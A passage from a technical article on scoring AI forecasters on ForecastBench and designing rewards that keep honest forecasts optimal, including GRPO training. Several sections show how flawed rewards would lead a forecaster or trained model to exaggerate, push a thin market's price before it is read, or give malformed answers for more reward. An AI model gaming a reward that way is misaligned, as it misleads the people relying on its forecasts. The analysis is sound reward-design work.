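The model needs enough overlap between forecasters. Without the bridging model, we could add 0.05 to the early forecaster's effect, subtract 0.05 from the difficulty of questions 1 and 2, and fit the data equally well. This is a practical problem for ForecastBench, because the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of the two relied entirely on intermediate models.

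The bridging model's skill also has to stay the same over time. A language model without web search has less information about current events as its training data ages. If that worsens the bridging model's score by 0.01 on questions 3 and 4, those questions look harder than they are, and the late model's adjusted score comes out 0.01 too good. ForecastBench limits this error by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

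The other main assumption is that forecaster and question don't interact, meaning that each forecaster is ahead or behind by the same amount on every question. This can't be exactly true, because B led A by 0.02 on easy questions and 0.04 on hard ones, and no forecaster can have an edge in predicting a coin flip.

Dominus checked the same assumption for the market adjustment by grouping 423,396 forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%. The assumption turned out to be false. Forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%, and their edge differed by 0.035 between the extreme groups. That is twice the superforecasters' edge over the market, so a forecaster who happened to get more questions with prices near 50% could gain a lot. But the error seems to matter little in the comparison people care about most. The difference was only 0.013 among the 90 strongest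 entries, and reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the full pool moved their edge from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published its scores as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets an index of 100, one who always answers 50% gets 50, and one who is always certain and wrong gets 0. The square root undoes the squaring in the Brier score, which makes the index easier to interpret. An index of 70 is what a forecaster would get by saying 70% for everything that happened and 30% for everything that didn't. It isn't the percentage of forecasts that were right. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, point out that a forecaster who said 51% and 49% instead would be on the right side every time and get an index of 51.

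The index doesn't adjust for base rates or question difficulty. If 10% of questions resolve Yes, always answering 10% gives a Brier score of 0.09 and an index of 70. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty before applying the formula.

The square root also makes the same improvement look bigger for a better forecaster. Going from a Brier score of 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point, while going from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. This means the order of the steps matters when combining market and dataset questions:

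| | Market Brier score | Dataset Brier score | Index of the average score | Average of the two indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster C | 0.04 | 0.16 | 68.4 | 70.0 |
| Forecaster D | 0.09 | 0.10 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

ForecastBench averages the Brier scores first, which keeps the ranking the same. Kevin Murphy averages the two indices in his main comparisons, which can change the ranking.

Kučinskas and colleagues originally called the index strictly proper, but withdrew the claim after readers objected. With a single question, the index reduces to the absolute error, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. This distortion shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. In their simulation, the best report with ten independent questions is already very close to the honest one.

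Published indices from different dates aren't comparable either. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and their edge on market questions has stayed at 0.0173, but their market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. The pool had become harder, which raised γ̄ by about 37% and lowered everyone's index.

### Have AI forecasters caught up with superforecasters?

In its July 2026 statement, the Forecasting Research Institute ranked a system from the startup Cassi AI as the best AI forecaster on ForecastBench. A test comparing its accuracy with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is no evidence that it was worse. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions,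 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

Older figures that still circulate show superforecasters ahead. In October 2025, they scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 (lower is better). In March 2026, they scored 70.6 on the Brier Index and the best AI systems scored 67.9 (higher is better). The institute's trend line at that time projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in May 2027, but they did so about ten months earlier.

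The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. On market questions, Dominus calculates an edge over the price of 0.0220 for Cassi and 0.0173 for the superforecasters. His confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference, so the true difference could be 0.02 in favor of either. The comparison also assumes that the market was equally hard to beat on both sets of questions. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, Cassi's edge is more impressive than the superforecasters'.

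Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts once, two years earlier, largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. ForecastBench uses the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, which provides some of the benefit of a team without the discussion. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

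Good Judgment also asks how much of the AI systems' success on market questions comes from copying prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. ForecastBench's own baseline models had a typical index on market questions of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9.

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after he corrected for multiple tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters would each have done so if tested alone. So parity on market questions means that both sides slightly beat a price they could see, while most AI entries still do worse than that price.

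### Standardized scores and item-response models

Forecasting tournaments had this problem long before language models, because people choose which questions to answer. The Good Judgment Project, the research project that first identified superforecasters, standardized scores within each question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) uses the same method:

standardized score = (b − question's mean score) ÷ question's standard deviation

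Dividing by the standard deviation stops a few questions with widely scattered scores from dominating the average, but it can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose everyone's forecasts are close to 10%. The scores are about nine times as spread out if the event happens as if it doesn't, because (1 − p)² changes nine times as fast as p² near p = 0.1. The division therefore counts a Yes only a ninth as much as a No, and a forecaster who believes 10% would do best by reporting about 1%. Subtracting a large crowd's mean score, without dividing, doesn't create this incentive.

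Comparisons also need to correct for timing, since someone who answers the day before the deadline knows more than someone who answers earlier. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) standardizes scores separately for each question and day, and fills in the median score for the days before a person's first forecast. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) more simply compares each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts from different people, who had almost the same information.

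Item-response models come from school testing, where students often take different but overlapping tests. A standard version gives the chance that person i answers item j correctly as:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s_j(θ_i − d_j)))

Here θ is the person's ability, d is the item's difficulty and s is a slope that determines how sharply the item separates strong from weak people. For two people with abilities of 1 and 0 and an item with a difficulty of 0, a slope of 2 gives chances of 88% and 50%, while a slope of 0.2 gives 55% and 50%.

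*An IRT forecasting model* adapts this to probability forecasts, putting forecasters' expertise and events' difficulty on one scale. The slope allows one kind of interaction that the two-way model rules out. For example, a question about tomorrow's share price can have a slope near zero, so that it hardly affects anyone's estimated ability. But the model can't represent a specialist who is good at elections and bad at economics unless it includes more than one kind of ability. It also has more parameters than the two-way model, and they are hard to estimate when only a few forecasters answered each question.

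### Selection that the adjustment misses

A forecaster can raise its adjusted score by choosing questions that suit it, even if they aren't easy. Suppose one is 0.05 better than everyone else on elections and average on all other topics. If elections make up a tenth of the pool, its average lead across all questions is 0.005, but by answering only election questions it gets an adjusted lead of 0.05. The difficulty estimates can't correct this, because the questions are no easier for anyone else. ForecastBench deals with this by requiring forecasts on at least 95% of a round's questions and entering a forecast of 50% for any that are missing.

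Questions that resolve Yes early, like the one about the Starship launch, cause a different bias. Imagine 100 events that each have a 20% chance of happening within a year, at a steady rate. After six months, about ten have happened and their questions have resolved Yes, while the other 90 are still open. A forecaster that correctly said 20% scores 0.64 on the resolved questions, although its expected score was 0.16.

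Comparing forecasters with the market doesn't remove this bias, which favours forecasters who lean towards Yes. If the market also said 20%, a forecaster who said 40% has an edge of +0.28 on the ten resolved questions, although its expected edge over all 100 is −0.04.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured the effect on 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. When he collected the data in August 2024, only 35 of the questions had deadlines still to come. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026; they captured it in 2021. Including those 35 raised the frequency of Yes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

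The remedy is to keep only questions whose original deadline has passed and drop the rest, even if their outcomes are known. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that grouping questions by how long they actually took to resolve brings the bias back, because the group that resolved quickly contains the events that happened surprisingly early.

ForecastBench originally scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's latest forecast, according to slides from ForecastBench (2025). This kept slow-resolving questions in the sample but rewarded forecasters for agreeing with the crowd.

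Filtering questions by their probability can also penalize good forecasts. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks about simulated worlds, including the strategy game FreeCiv, and selects questions so that their probabilities are spread out. Suppose that only 10% of events of some type happen, but the selected questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who sensibly answers 10% to every question has an average Brier score 1/12 + (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.243 worse than a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Someone who always answers 50% does only 1/12, or 0.083, worse. This effect may partly explain why models without access to prices scored worse than a constant 50% forecast on the price-filtered Polymarket questions.

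When the researchers reweighted the FreeCiv questions to undo the selection, the average shortfall of their 24 models changed only from 0.141 to 0.143, and the models stayed in nearly the same order.

### Do rankings survive a different adjustment?

Kevin Murphy's data allow a direct check. He used two sets of 200 ForecastBench questions, from October and November 2025. xAI's Grok 4.20 answered only the first set and got a Brier Index of 70.5. Foresight-32B, a system from Lightning Rod Labs, answered only the second and got 69.3. That is a raw lead of 1.2 points for Grok, but three other forecasters answered both sets, and each can serve as a bridge. If a bridge scored higher on the second set, that set was probably easier, and Grok's lead should be larger by the same amount:

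| Bridge | First set | Second set | Grok's implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's own agent | 71.9 | 74.9 | 4.2 |
| Cassi | 71.0 | 70.8 | 1.0 |
| Market prices and base rates, no language model | 69.0 | 70.8 | 3.0 |

With ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment, Grok's lead is 0.9. Grok is ahead in every comparison, but its lead varies more than fourfold. The choice of bridge also affects which set looks easier, since Cassi did slightly worse on the second. A single bridge's luck and particular strengths affect the comparison, so it is better to use many at once, as the two-way model does.

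Larger checks suggest that adjusted rankings are fairly reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute simulated forecasters with a known true ranking who answered different questions. Dominus reports that the difficulty-adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.81 for Metaculus-style peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* randomly split each round's real market questions in half and found an average correlation of 0.87 between the Brier rankings from the two halves. A typical round has about 50 entries, many of them far apart in ability, so entries close in rank could still easily swap places even with a correlation that high.

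## Can a reward pay only for beating the baseline and still elicit honest forecasts?

It can, as long as the forecaster also pays when it does worse than the baseline. An organiser who can already see the market price has no reason to pay for forecasts that repeat it, and the obvious alternative is to pay each forecaster its edge. If the baseline is b, the forecaster believes the event has a probability q, and it reports p, then its expected reward is:

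(b − q)² − (p − q)²

The report appears only in the second term, so subtracting the baseline's score changes every report's expected reward by the same amount, and p = q is still the best choice. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) states the general principle that a proper score stays proper if we add any quantity that depends on the outcome but not on the report.

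Suppose the baseline is 0.3 and the forecaster believes 0.4:

| Report | Reward if Yes | Reward if No | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| 0.5 | +0.24 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 1.0 | +0.49 | −0.91 | −0.35 |

An honest forecaster's expected reward is (b − q)², the divergence between its belief q and the baseline b. With log scores, the expected reward is instead the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)). Both are zero only when belief and baseline agree.

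These are the forecaster's own expectations, which may be wrong. If it believes the chance is 0.5 when the true chance is 0.35, it expects to earn 0.04 against a baseline of 0.3 but will lose 0.02 on average.

### When the forecaster can move the baseline

The argument fails if the forecaster can influence the baseline b. Suppose the forecaster agrees with a market price of 0.60, so honest reporting would earn nothing. If the market is thin, the forecaster could sell enough contracts to push the price down to 0.30 just before the evaluator reads it, and then report 0.60. Its expected reward would rise to 0.09, which may be worth more than the trading costs.

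A baseline that averages everyone's forecasts has the same weakness if it includes the forecaster's own. Suppose one forecaster believes the probability is 0.4 and the only other forecaster reports 0.1. If the first reports honestly, the average is 0.25 and its expected edge over the average is 0.0225. If it reports 0.3 instead, the average falls to 0.20 and its expected edge rises to 0.03. Moving towards the other forecaster's report worsens its own expected score, but worsens the baseline's by more. With n forecasters, the best report is 1/(n + 1) of the way from the forecaster's belief to the average of the others' reports, so the distortion is small in a large crowd.

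Subtracting the average of everyone's scores, instead of the score of the average forecast, avoids the problem. Including the forecaster's own score in that average only multiplies its reward by (n − 1)/n.

The person paying can also have a reason to distort the baseline. In *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*, Vitali and Pinson (2025) design a market where a client, such as a wind-power company, pays an amount agreed in advance for forecasts from several sellers. They considered letting the payment depend on how much the forecasts improve on the client's own, but the client could then overstate the accuracy of its own forecasts to pay less, so someone would have to audit it.

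### Cutting losses to zero

Paying forecasters for positive edges and ignoring negative ones gives them a reason to misreport their beliefs, though an organiser may be tempted to do it because charging for losses is awkward. Suppose the baseline and the forecaster's belief are both 0.3. An honest report earns 0 whatever happens. A report of 1.0 earns 0.49 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, because the loss of 0.91 is ignored. Its expected reward is therefore 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147, even though the forecaster has nothing to add to the baseline.

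This kind of reward can also encourage exaggeration in the wrong direction. When there is no penalty for scoring worse than the baseline, the best report is always 0 or 1. Reporting 1 has an expected reward of q(1 − b)², and reporting 0 has (1 − q)b². With a baseline of 0.3, reporting 1 is better whenever q is above about 0.155. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.2, which is below the baseline, would therefore still do best by reporting that the event is certain to happen.

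Ignoring losses is like letting the forecaster withdraw any answer that turns out to score worse than the baseline. Counting only part of each loss weakens the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it. If half of each loss counts, a forecaster whose belief and baseline are both 0.3 maximises its expected reward by reporting about 0.46.

No other formula avoids this problem. If the baseline is strictly between 0 and 1, a proper reward that is never negative and gives zero for copying the baseline must always be zero. To see why, suppose a forecaster's belief equals the baseline. Its honest report gets zero, so no other report can have a positive expected reward. Since the forecaster considers both outcomes possible, a reward that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero under both.

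An organiser who can't charge forecasters for losing to the baseline can add a flat amount to every payment. With Brier scores, the edge over the baseline is never below −1, so a payment of 1 plus the edge is never negative, and honest forecasts still maximise the expected payment. But the organiser then pays 1 to anyone who copies the baseline.

### A fixed prize for beating the baseline

Suppose instead that the organiser pays a fixed prize whenever the forecaster scores better than the baseline. If the baseline is 0.3 and the forecaster believes the probability is 0.4, an honest report wins only if the event happens, which the forecaster thinks has a 40% chance. Reporting 0.29 wins if the event doesn't happen, which has a 60% chance. The prize therefore encourages the forecaster to report less than the baseline even though it thinks the baseline is too low.

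The reward now depends only on the direction of the forecaster's disagreement with the baseline, not its size, so the forecaster does best by moving towards whichever outcome they think more likely. The share of questions on which a forecaster beats the market is a flawed measure of skill for the same reason. If a market correctly prices events at 10%, someone who answers 9% every time will beat it on 90% of questions. Colin's *How Traditional NWS Verification Encourages “Hedging”, and a Possible Remedy* makes a similar point about American weather forecasting, that competing against a rival is a different task from forecasting accurately.

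Unequal prizes can give forecasters a reason to report on the side of the baseline they believe is right. With a baseline of 0.3, the organiser could pay 70 cents for a report above 0.3 if the event happens, and 30 cents for a report of 0.3 or below if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 0.4 then expects 28 cents from reporting above 0.3 and 18 cents from reporting 0.3 or below. Like the scores that Taggart and Loveday build around a base rate, this reward is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.31 and 0.99 always earn the same. It also pays 21 cents on average to someone who just copies the baseline.

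### Dividing by the baseline's score

Skill scores divide by the baseline's score instead of subtracting it, which can make a proper score improper. Suppose an evaluator calculates skill on a single question with a baseline of 0.3. The baseline's Brier score is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes the forecaster's errors count more than five times as much after a No as after a Yes. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.3 maximizes its expected skill by reporting about 0.07, which gives an expected skill of 0.43, compared with 0 for reporting honestly.

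The distortion fades if the evaluator averages both scores over many questions before dividing. Here are the best reports for a forecaster who believes 0.3 on every one of n independent questions, with the same baseline of 0.3:

| Questions averaged | Best report | Expected skill from misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.0001 |

With 100 questions, the baseline's average score hardly depends on luck, so the evaluator divides by something close to a constant. In a second paper from 1973, Allan Murphy reached the same conclusion about skill scores in weather forecasting. He found that calculating skill separately for each forecast may encourage a lot of hedging, meaning reports that differ from the forecaster's beliefs. Calculating it over a whole collection encourages only a little hedging, and the resulting score is approximately strictly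 proper for collections of at least 100 forecasts.

The ratio is proper even for a single question if the denominator is fixed in advance. Jolliffe and Stephenson give the example of π(1 − π), where π is a long-run base rate estimated from other data. The uniform baseline also qualifies on binary questions, because it scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. A hindsight base rate doesn't qualify because it depends on the outcomes, and neither does a past base rate if the evaluator divides by the score that rate actually got on the test questions, as in the table above.

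Dividing by other quantities that depend on the outcome causes similar problems, sometimes in the opposite direction. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers dividing each forecaster's score by the sum of everyone's scores, where higher scores are better. When the less likely outcome happens, most scores are low, so the division increases the reward of anyone who did well. Forecasters therefore have an incentive to shift their reports towards that outcome.

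Developers should avoid using single-question skill scores as rewards. The plain difference between the forecaster's score and the baseline's, which Wheatcroft recommends for statistical reasons, also preserves the incentive to forecast honestly.

### Four designs that keep honesty optimal

Robin Hanson's market scoring rule pays for improvements on the previous forecast. A sponsor posts a starting probability, and anyone may replace the current one. When the question resolves, each person receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the forecast they replaced. Suppose the sponsor starts at 0.5, Ann moves the forecast to 0.6, and Ben moves it to 0.8. With log scores:

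| | Ann (0.5 to 0.6) | Ben (0.6 to 0.8) | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.18 | +0.29 | −0.47 |
| No | −0.22 | −0.69 | +0.92 |

(The last row is off by 0.01 because of rounding.) The intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the first forecast and the last. If the first forecast is 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most ln 2, about 0.69, however many people take part. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe the log version as the theoretical foundation of platforms such as Polymarket.

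Honesty is optimal for anyone who reports only once, but someone who can report again later may gain by misleading others first. Suppose a trader who believes the probability is 0.8 moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.2. Another trader takes this as a sign of inside knowledge and moves it to 0.1, and the first trader then moves it to 0.8. The first trader's expected total is 0.72, compared with 0.19 for going straight to 0.8, and the extra comes from the trader they misled. If nobody reacts, the bluff earns nothing extra, because the rewards for moving from 0.5 to 0.2 and back cancel.

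Kelly betting converts a forecast into a set of bets. The bettor divides a bankroll between the outcomes in proportion to its own probabilities. At a market price of m, a dollar placed on Yes buys 1/m contracts, so a bettor who puts a fraction p of its money on Yes and the rest on No multiplies its bankroll by p/m if Yes and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if No. The logarithm of the growth after a Yes is:

ln(p/m) = ln p − ln m

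The log growth of the bettor's bankroll equals its log score minus the market's, whether the outcome is Yes or No. If the market's probability is 0.6 and the bettor correctly forecasts 0.7, its bankroll grows by 17% after a Yes and shrinks by 25% after a No, for an average log growth of about 0.022 per bet. If it instead forecasts 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7, the average is −0.13, and it will typically lose more than 90% of its money over 20 such bets.

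The equivalence depends on measuring the logarithm of wealth. Expected wealth rises linearly with the amount bet on an underpriced outcome, so a bettor maximising it should stake everything. If the price is 0.6 and the true chance is 0.7, staking everything has an expected gain of 17% per bet, compared with 4% for Kelly betting, but it also carries a 97% chance of losing everything within ten bets.

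The equivalence also requires a market with no fees and no gap between buying and selling prices. If a contract costs 62 cents to buy but can be sold for only 58, bettors who put the probability at 60% and 61% will both stay out, so their trading won't show that their forecasts differ. Real trading adds decisions that a forecast doesn't settle. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed prediction-market trading with the forecaster held fixed and found that rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk improved the results considerably, though in a modest sample.

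In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, Beuoy (2026) has forecasters bet against each other instead of against a market. In his example, Bob and Alice each start with $50 and, at the start of each quarter of a basketball game, forecast one team's chance of winning. Bob says 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice says 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. If the team wins, both have an average Brier score of 0.145. But Bob moves to Alice's number a quarter late each time, and by the end he has lost $9.45 to her, whichever team wins.

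This works well for comparing fixed models, but it would be unsafe as a reward because the odds depend on both forecasts. Their first bet is at 65%, halfway between their probabilities. If Bob believed 80% and cared only about the logarithm of his wealth after that one bet, he would do best to report about 72%, which would get him better odds.

Robert Winkler's asymmetric rules, published in 1994, are a proper alternative to the skill ratio. With Brier scores, the rule divides the edge by (1 − b)² if the report is above the baseline and by b² if it is below. A forecast of 0 or 1 that proves correct then scores 1, and copying the baseline scores 0. The rule stays proper because the denominator depends on the report and not on the outcome. If forecasters report on the opposite side of the baseline from their true belief, their expected edge is negative, and dividing it by a positive number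 leaves it negative. On the same side as their belief, the denominator is constant, so the honest report is best.

With a baseline of 0.3, an honest forecaster who believes the probability is 0.4 has an expected score of 0.02, while one who believes it is 0.2 has an expected score of 0.11. The first forecast is a seventh of the way from the baseline to 1, the second is a third of the way from the baseline to 0, and the expected scores are the squares of these fractions.

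The last group of designs makes forecasters each other's baseline, as Metaculus's peer score does. The competitive rule of Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak, which Witkowski and colleagues describe, turns the same comparison into payments, which the organiser doesn't need to fund because they add up to zero. Wagering rules extend this to forecasters with different stakes. Each one's profit is its stake multiplied by the difference between its score and the stake-weighted average. Here the event happened, and the score is one minus the Brier score:

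| Forecast | Stake | Score | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $10 | 0.96 | +$1.35 |
| 0.6 | $10 | 0.84 | +$0.15 |
| 0.5 | $20 | 0.75 | −$1.50 |

Nobody can lose more than their stake, because all scores are between 0 and 1. Vitali and Pinson adapt rules of this kind for their forecasting market because such rules keep honesty optimal and the budget balanced. They note the drawback that the rules reward accuracy rather than what a forecaster adds to the combined forecast. Two sellers with identical, accurate forecasts both do well even though the client needs only one of the forecasts.

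### Contests and fixed stakes

A contest that rewards only the best forecaster removes the incentive to report honestly, even if it ranks entrants by a proper score. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and a rival reports 0.9. If the first forecaster reports 0.8, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it believes has a 20% chance. Reporting anything above 0.9 would raise its expected chance of winning to 80%.

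People do act on such incentives. The winner of a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict American college basketball games said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then looked for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some misreports must do as well as the truth. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy a better chance of winning. With two entrants, the first one's chance of winning is:

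1/2 + (own score − rival's score)/2

Since a forecaster's chance of winning is a proper score plus a term the forecaster can't affect, honesty is optimal. But luck matters a great deal. If two forecasters honestly report probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 under the Brier score, the first wins with a probability of 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. The proposal for a contest with many independent events is to run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance of picking the best forecaster then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

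Bets of a fixed size have a different problem. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to estimate American economic indicators, such as inflation, before their official release. For one of their two measures, they simulated a $1 bet every hour on the Polymarket range that contained each agent's latest estimate. They argue that this rewards the agent precisely for beating the crowd, because a correct bet pays more when the crowd thought that range unlikely.

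But the expected payout on a $1 bet is the outcome's true probability divided by its price, so the best bet is on the most underpriced range, which may not be the likeliest. Suppose an agent had these beliefs about monthly inflation:

| Inflation | Market price | Agent's belief | Expected profit on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.3% | 0.30 | 0.28 | −7 cents |
| 0.4% | 0.10 | 0.12 | +20 cents |

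An agent that gives its honest best estimate, 0.2%, expects no profit. An agent trained on this reward would learn to say 0.4%, which it thinks has only a 12% chance of being right. Kelly betting avoids this because the agent spreads its money over all three ranges, so its bets depend on all its probabilities.

### Declining to answer

If the reward is edge, declining to answer can earn zero, the same as copying the baseline. A forecaster that can see the baseline never expects to gain by declining, because an honest forecast has an expected reward of (b − q)², which is never negative. If the baseline is hidden, the forecaster may expect to lose by answering. Suppose a model's belief is 0.5 on a set of questions where it expects the market to have a Brier score of 0.19. Its own expected Brier score is 0.25, so its expected edge is −0.06 and it should decline. In either case, the forecaster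 has no reason to misreport when it does answer.

With a raw score, by contrast, a reward for declining can lead a forecaster to avoid uncertain events even when it knows far more about them than the market does. If it gets one minus its Brier score for answering and 0.80 for declining, it should decline whenever it believes the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.72.

The organiser should add up edges instead of averaging them over the answered questions. Suppose a forecaster expects an edge of 0.04 on one question and 0.01 on each of two others. Answering all three instead of only the first raises the total from 0.04 to 0.06 but lowers the average from 0.04 to 0.02, so averaging would reward the forecaster for skipping the other two. Vitali and Pinson pay nothing for missed forecasts, and suggest that a working market could also limit how many a seller may miss, for example to 10% of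 sessions.

Halawi and colleagues ran an early test of selective forecasting. Their system had a Brier score of 0.179 on the full test set, and the crowd had 0.149. On a separate validation set, they had found that the system did best relative to the crowd when the crowd was uncertain, the question had opened recently, and the system had found at least five relevant articles. On the 22% of test forecasts that met all three conditions, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. That lead is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be luck. If it's real, a system that made only those forecasts, with the rest counted as ties, would have an average edge over the crowd of about +0.0015 across the whole set, instead of −0.030.

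### Training on forecasts that beat the crowd

Halawi and colleagues also used the crowd's forecasts to choose training examples. They generated up to 16 forecasts with written reasoning for each question and date by varying the model, the prompt and the news articles. They kept a forecast only if its Brier score was better than the crowd's, then fine-tuned GPT-4 to imitate the ones they kept.

This selection rule works like the fixed prize, since a forecast either beats the crowd or doesn't. Suppose the crowd correctly puts the probability at 0.3 and the model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. When the event doesn't happen, the rule keeps the forecasts below 0.3, which average 0.15. When it does happen, the rule keeps those above 0.3, which average 0.45. Since the first case is more common, the kept forecasts average 0.24 overall, and a model that imitates them will learn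 to be overconfident.

The researchers foresaw this and added two safeguards. They discarded any forecast more than 0.15 away from the crowd's, and they averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's before using it as a target. In the example, the first safeguard raises the average target from 0.24 to 0.27, and the second raises it to 0.285. After averaging, no target could be more than 0.075 from the crowd's forecast, so the model mostly learned to reproduce the crowd's probabilities from news articles, without seeing those probabilities.

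Of 73,632 forecasts, 13,253 passed the filter, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the most recent 6,000. Adding this model to their system improved its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179. The system was well calibrated on the test questions and slightly underconfident on the validation questions, so the safeguards seem to have been enough.

More recent projects often reward a proper score directly, which makes such safeguards unnecessary. Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off between variance and bias in choosing whether to train on outcomes or market prices. Outcomes are right on average but noisier than prices, which carry over the market's mistakes. Levy trained on prices, which in effect rewarded agreement with the baseline. That reward would penalise a model for stating a correct disagreement with the market.

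## Does subtracting a baseline change what a model learns?

A developer might expect a model rewarded for beating the market to learn something different from one rewarded for its plain Brier score. Under GRPO, the two get exactly the same training. Suppose a model makes several rollouts on one question, with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, whose average is r̄. If the developer subtracts an amount c from every reward, the average falls by c as well, so each rollout's advantage stays the same:

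(r_i − c) − (r̄ − c) = r_i − r̄

The amount c can be anything that is the same for every rollout in the group, such as the score of a market, a crowd or a base-rate forecaster. It can even depend on the outcome, because all rollouts on a question share one outcome.

Here are four rollouts on a question that resolved Yes, when the market price was 0.7 and so the market's Brier score was 0.09:

| Forecast | Minus Brier score | Advantage | Edge over market | Advantage | Edge, losses cut to zero | Advantage |
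|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.34 | −0.55 | −0.34 | 0 | −0.0125 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.06 | −0.27 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.0125 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.14 | −0.07 | +0.14 | 0 | −0.0125 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.26 | 0.05 | +0.0375 |

The forecast of 0.6 lost to the market, but GRPO still encourages it, because it was better than the group's average.

If all four rollouts had forecast 0.2, each would have scored 0.55 worse than the market, but the model would have learned nothing from the question under GRPO. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that equal rewards within a group make every advantage zero. This happens whether the forecasts are equally good or equally bad.

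A baseline is still useful for judging the result of training. The public recipe from Thinking Machines rewards one minus the Brier score and uses the base rate only for comparison. Training GLM-5.3 this way lowered its Brier score on later questions from 0.205 to 0.153. Its skill relative to the base rate of the training questions rose from 0.11 to 0.33.

### Changes that don't cancel

Cutting losses to zero changes each rollout's reward by a different amount, so it does change the advantages. In the last column of the table, GRPO discourages 0.6 as strongly as 0.2. The distortion is worse when averaged over both outcomes. If the market is right that the chance is 0.7, the expected rewards for the four forecasts are 0.135, 0.099, 0.039 and 0.035, so training would favour 0.2, the forecast furthest from the true chance.

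GRPO doesn't cancel the effect of dividing by the market's score on the same question either, so single-question skill scores still create an incentive to exaggerate.

If each question's weight is chosen before the outcome is known, honest forecasts still get the best expected score, but the weights affect which questions the model improves on most. For example, dividing each question's score by b(1 − b), where b is the market price, makes a question priced at 0.95 count about five times as much as one priced at 0.50. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, it may get better at near-certain questions but do worse on open ones.

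The reward for declining to answer also matters, because a rollout without a forecast has no Brier score to compare with the baseline's. Suppose the rollout that said 0.2 had declined to answer. If the reward is edge and declining earns zero, the same as matching the market's score, declining gets an advantage of +0.07 and the forecast of 0.6 gets almost zero. If the reward is minus the Brier score and declining earns −0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5, declining gets −0.05 and the forecast of 0.6 gets +0.04.

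This could easily cause an accident. The Thinking Machines recipe gives malformed answers a reward of 0, which is the lowest possible when the reward is one minus the Brier score. If a developer switched the reward to edge but kept that rule, a malformed answer would earn the same reward as matching the market's score. The trained model in *Do Your Own Research* had an average edge of −0.065 on its test questions, so it would have scored higher on average by giving malformed answers.

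### Algorithms that compare across questions

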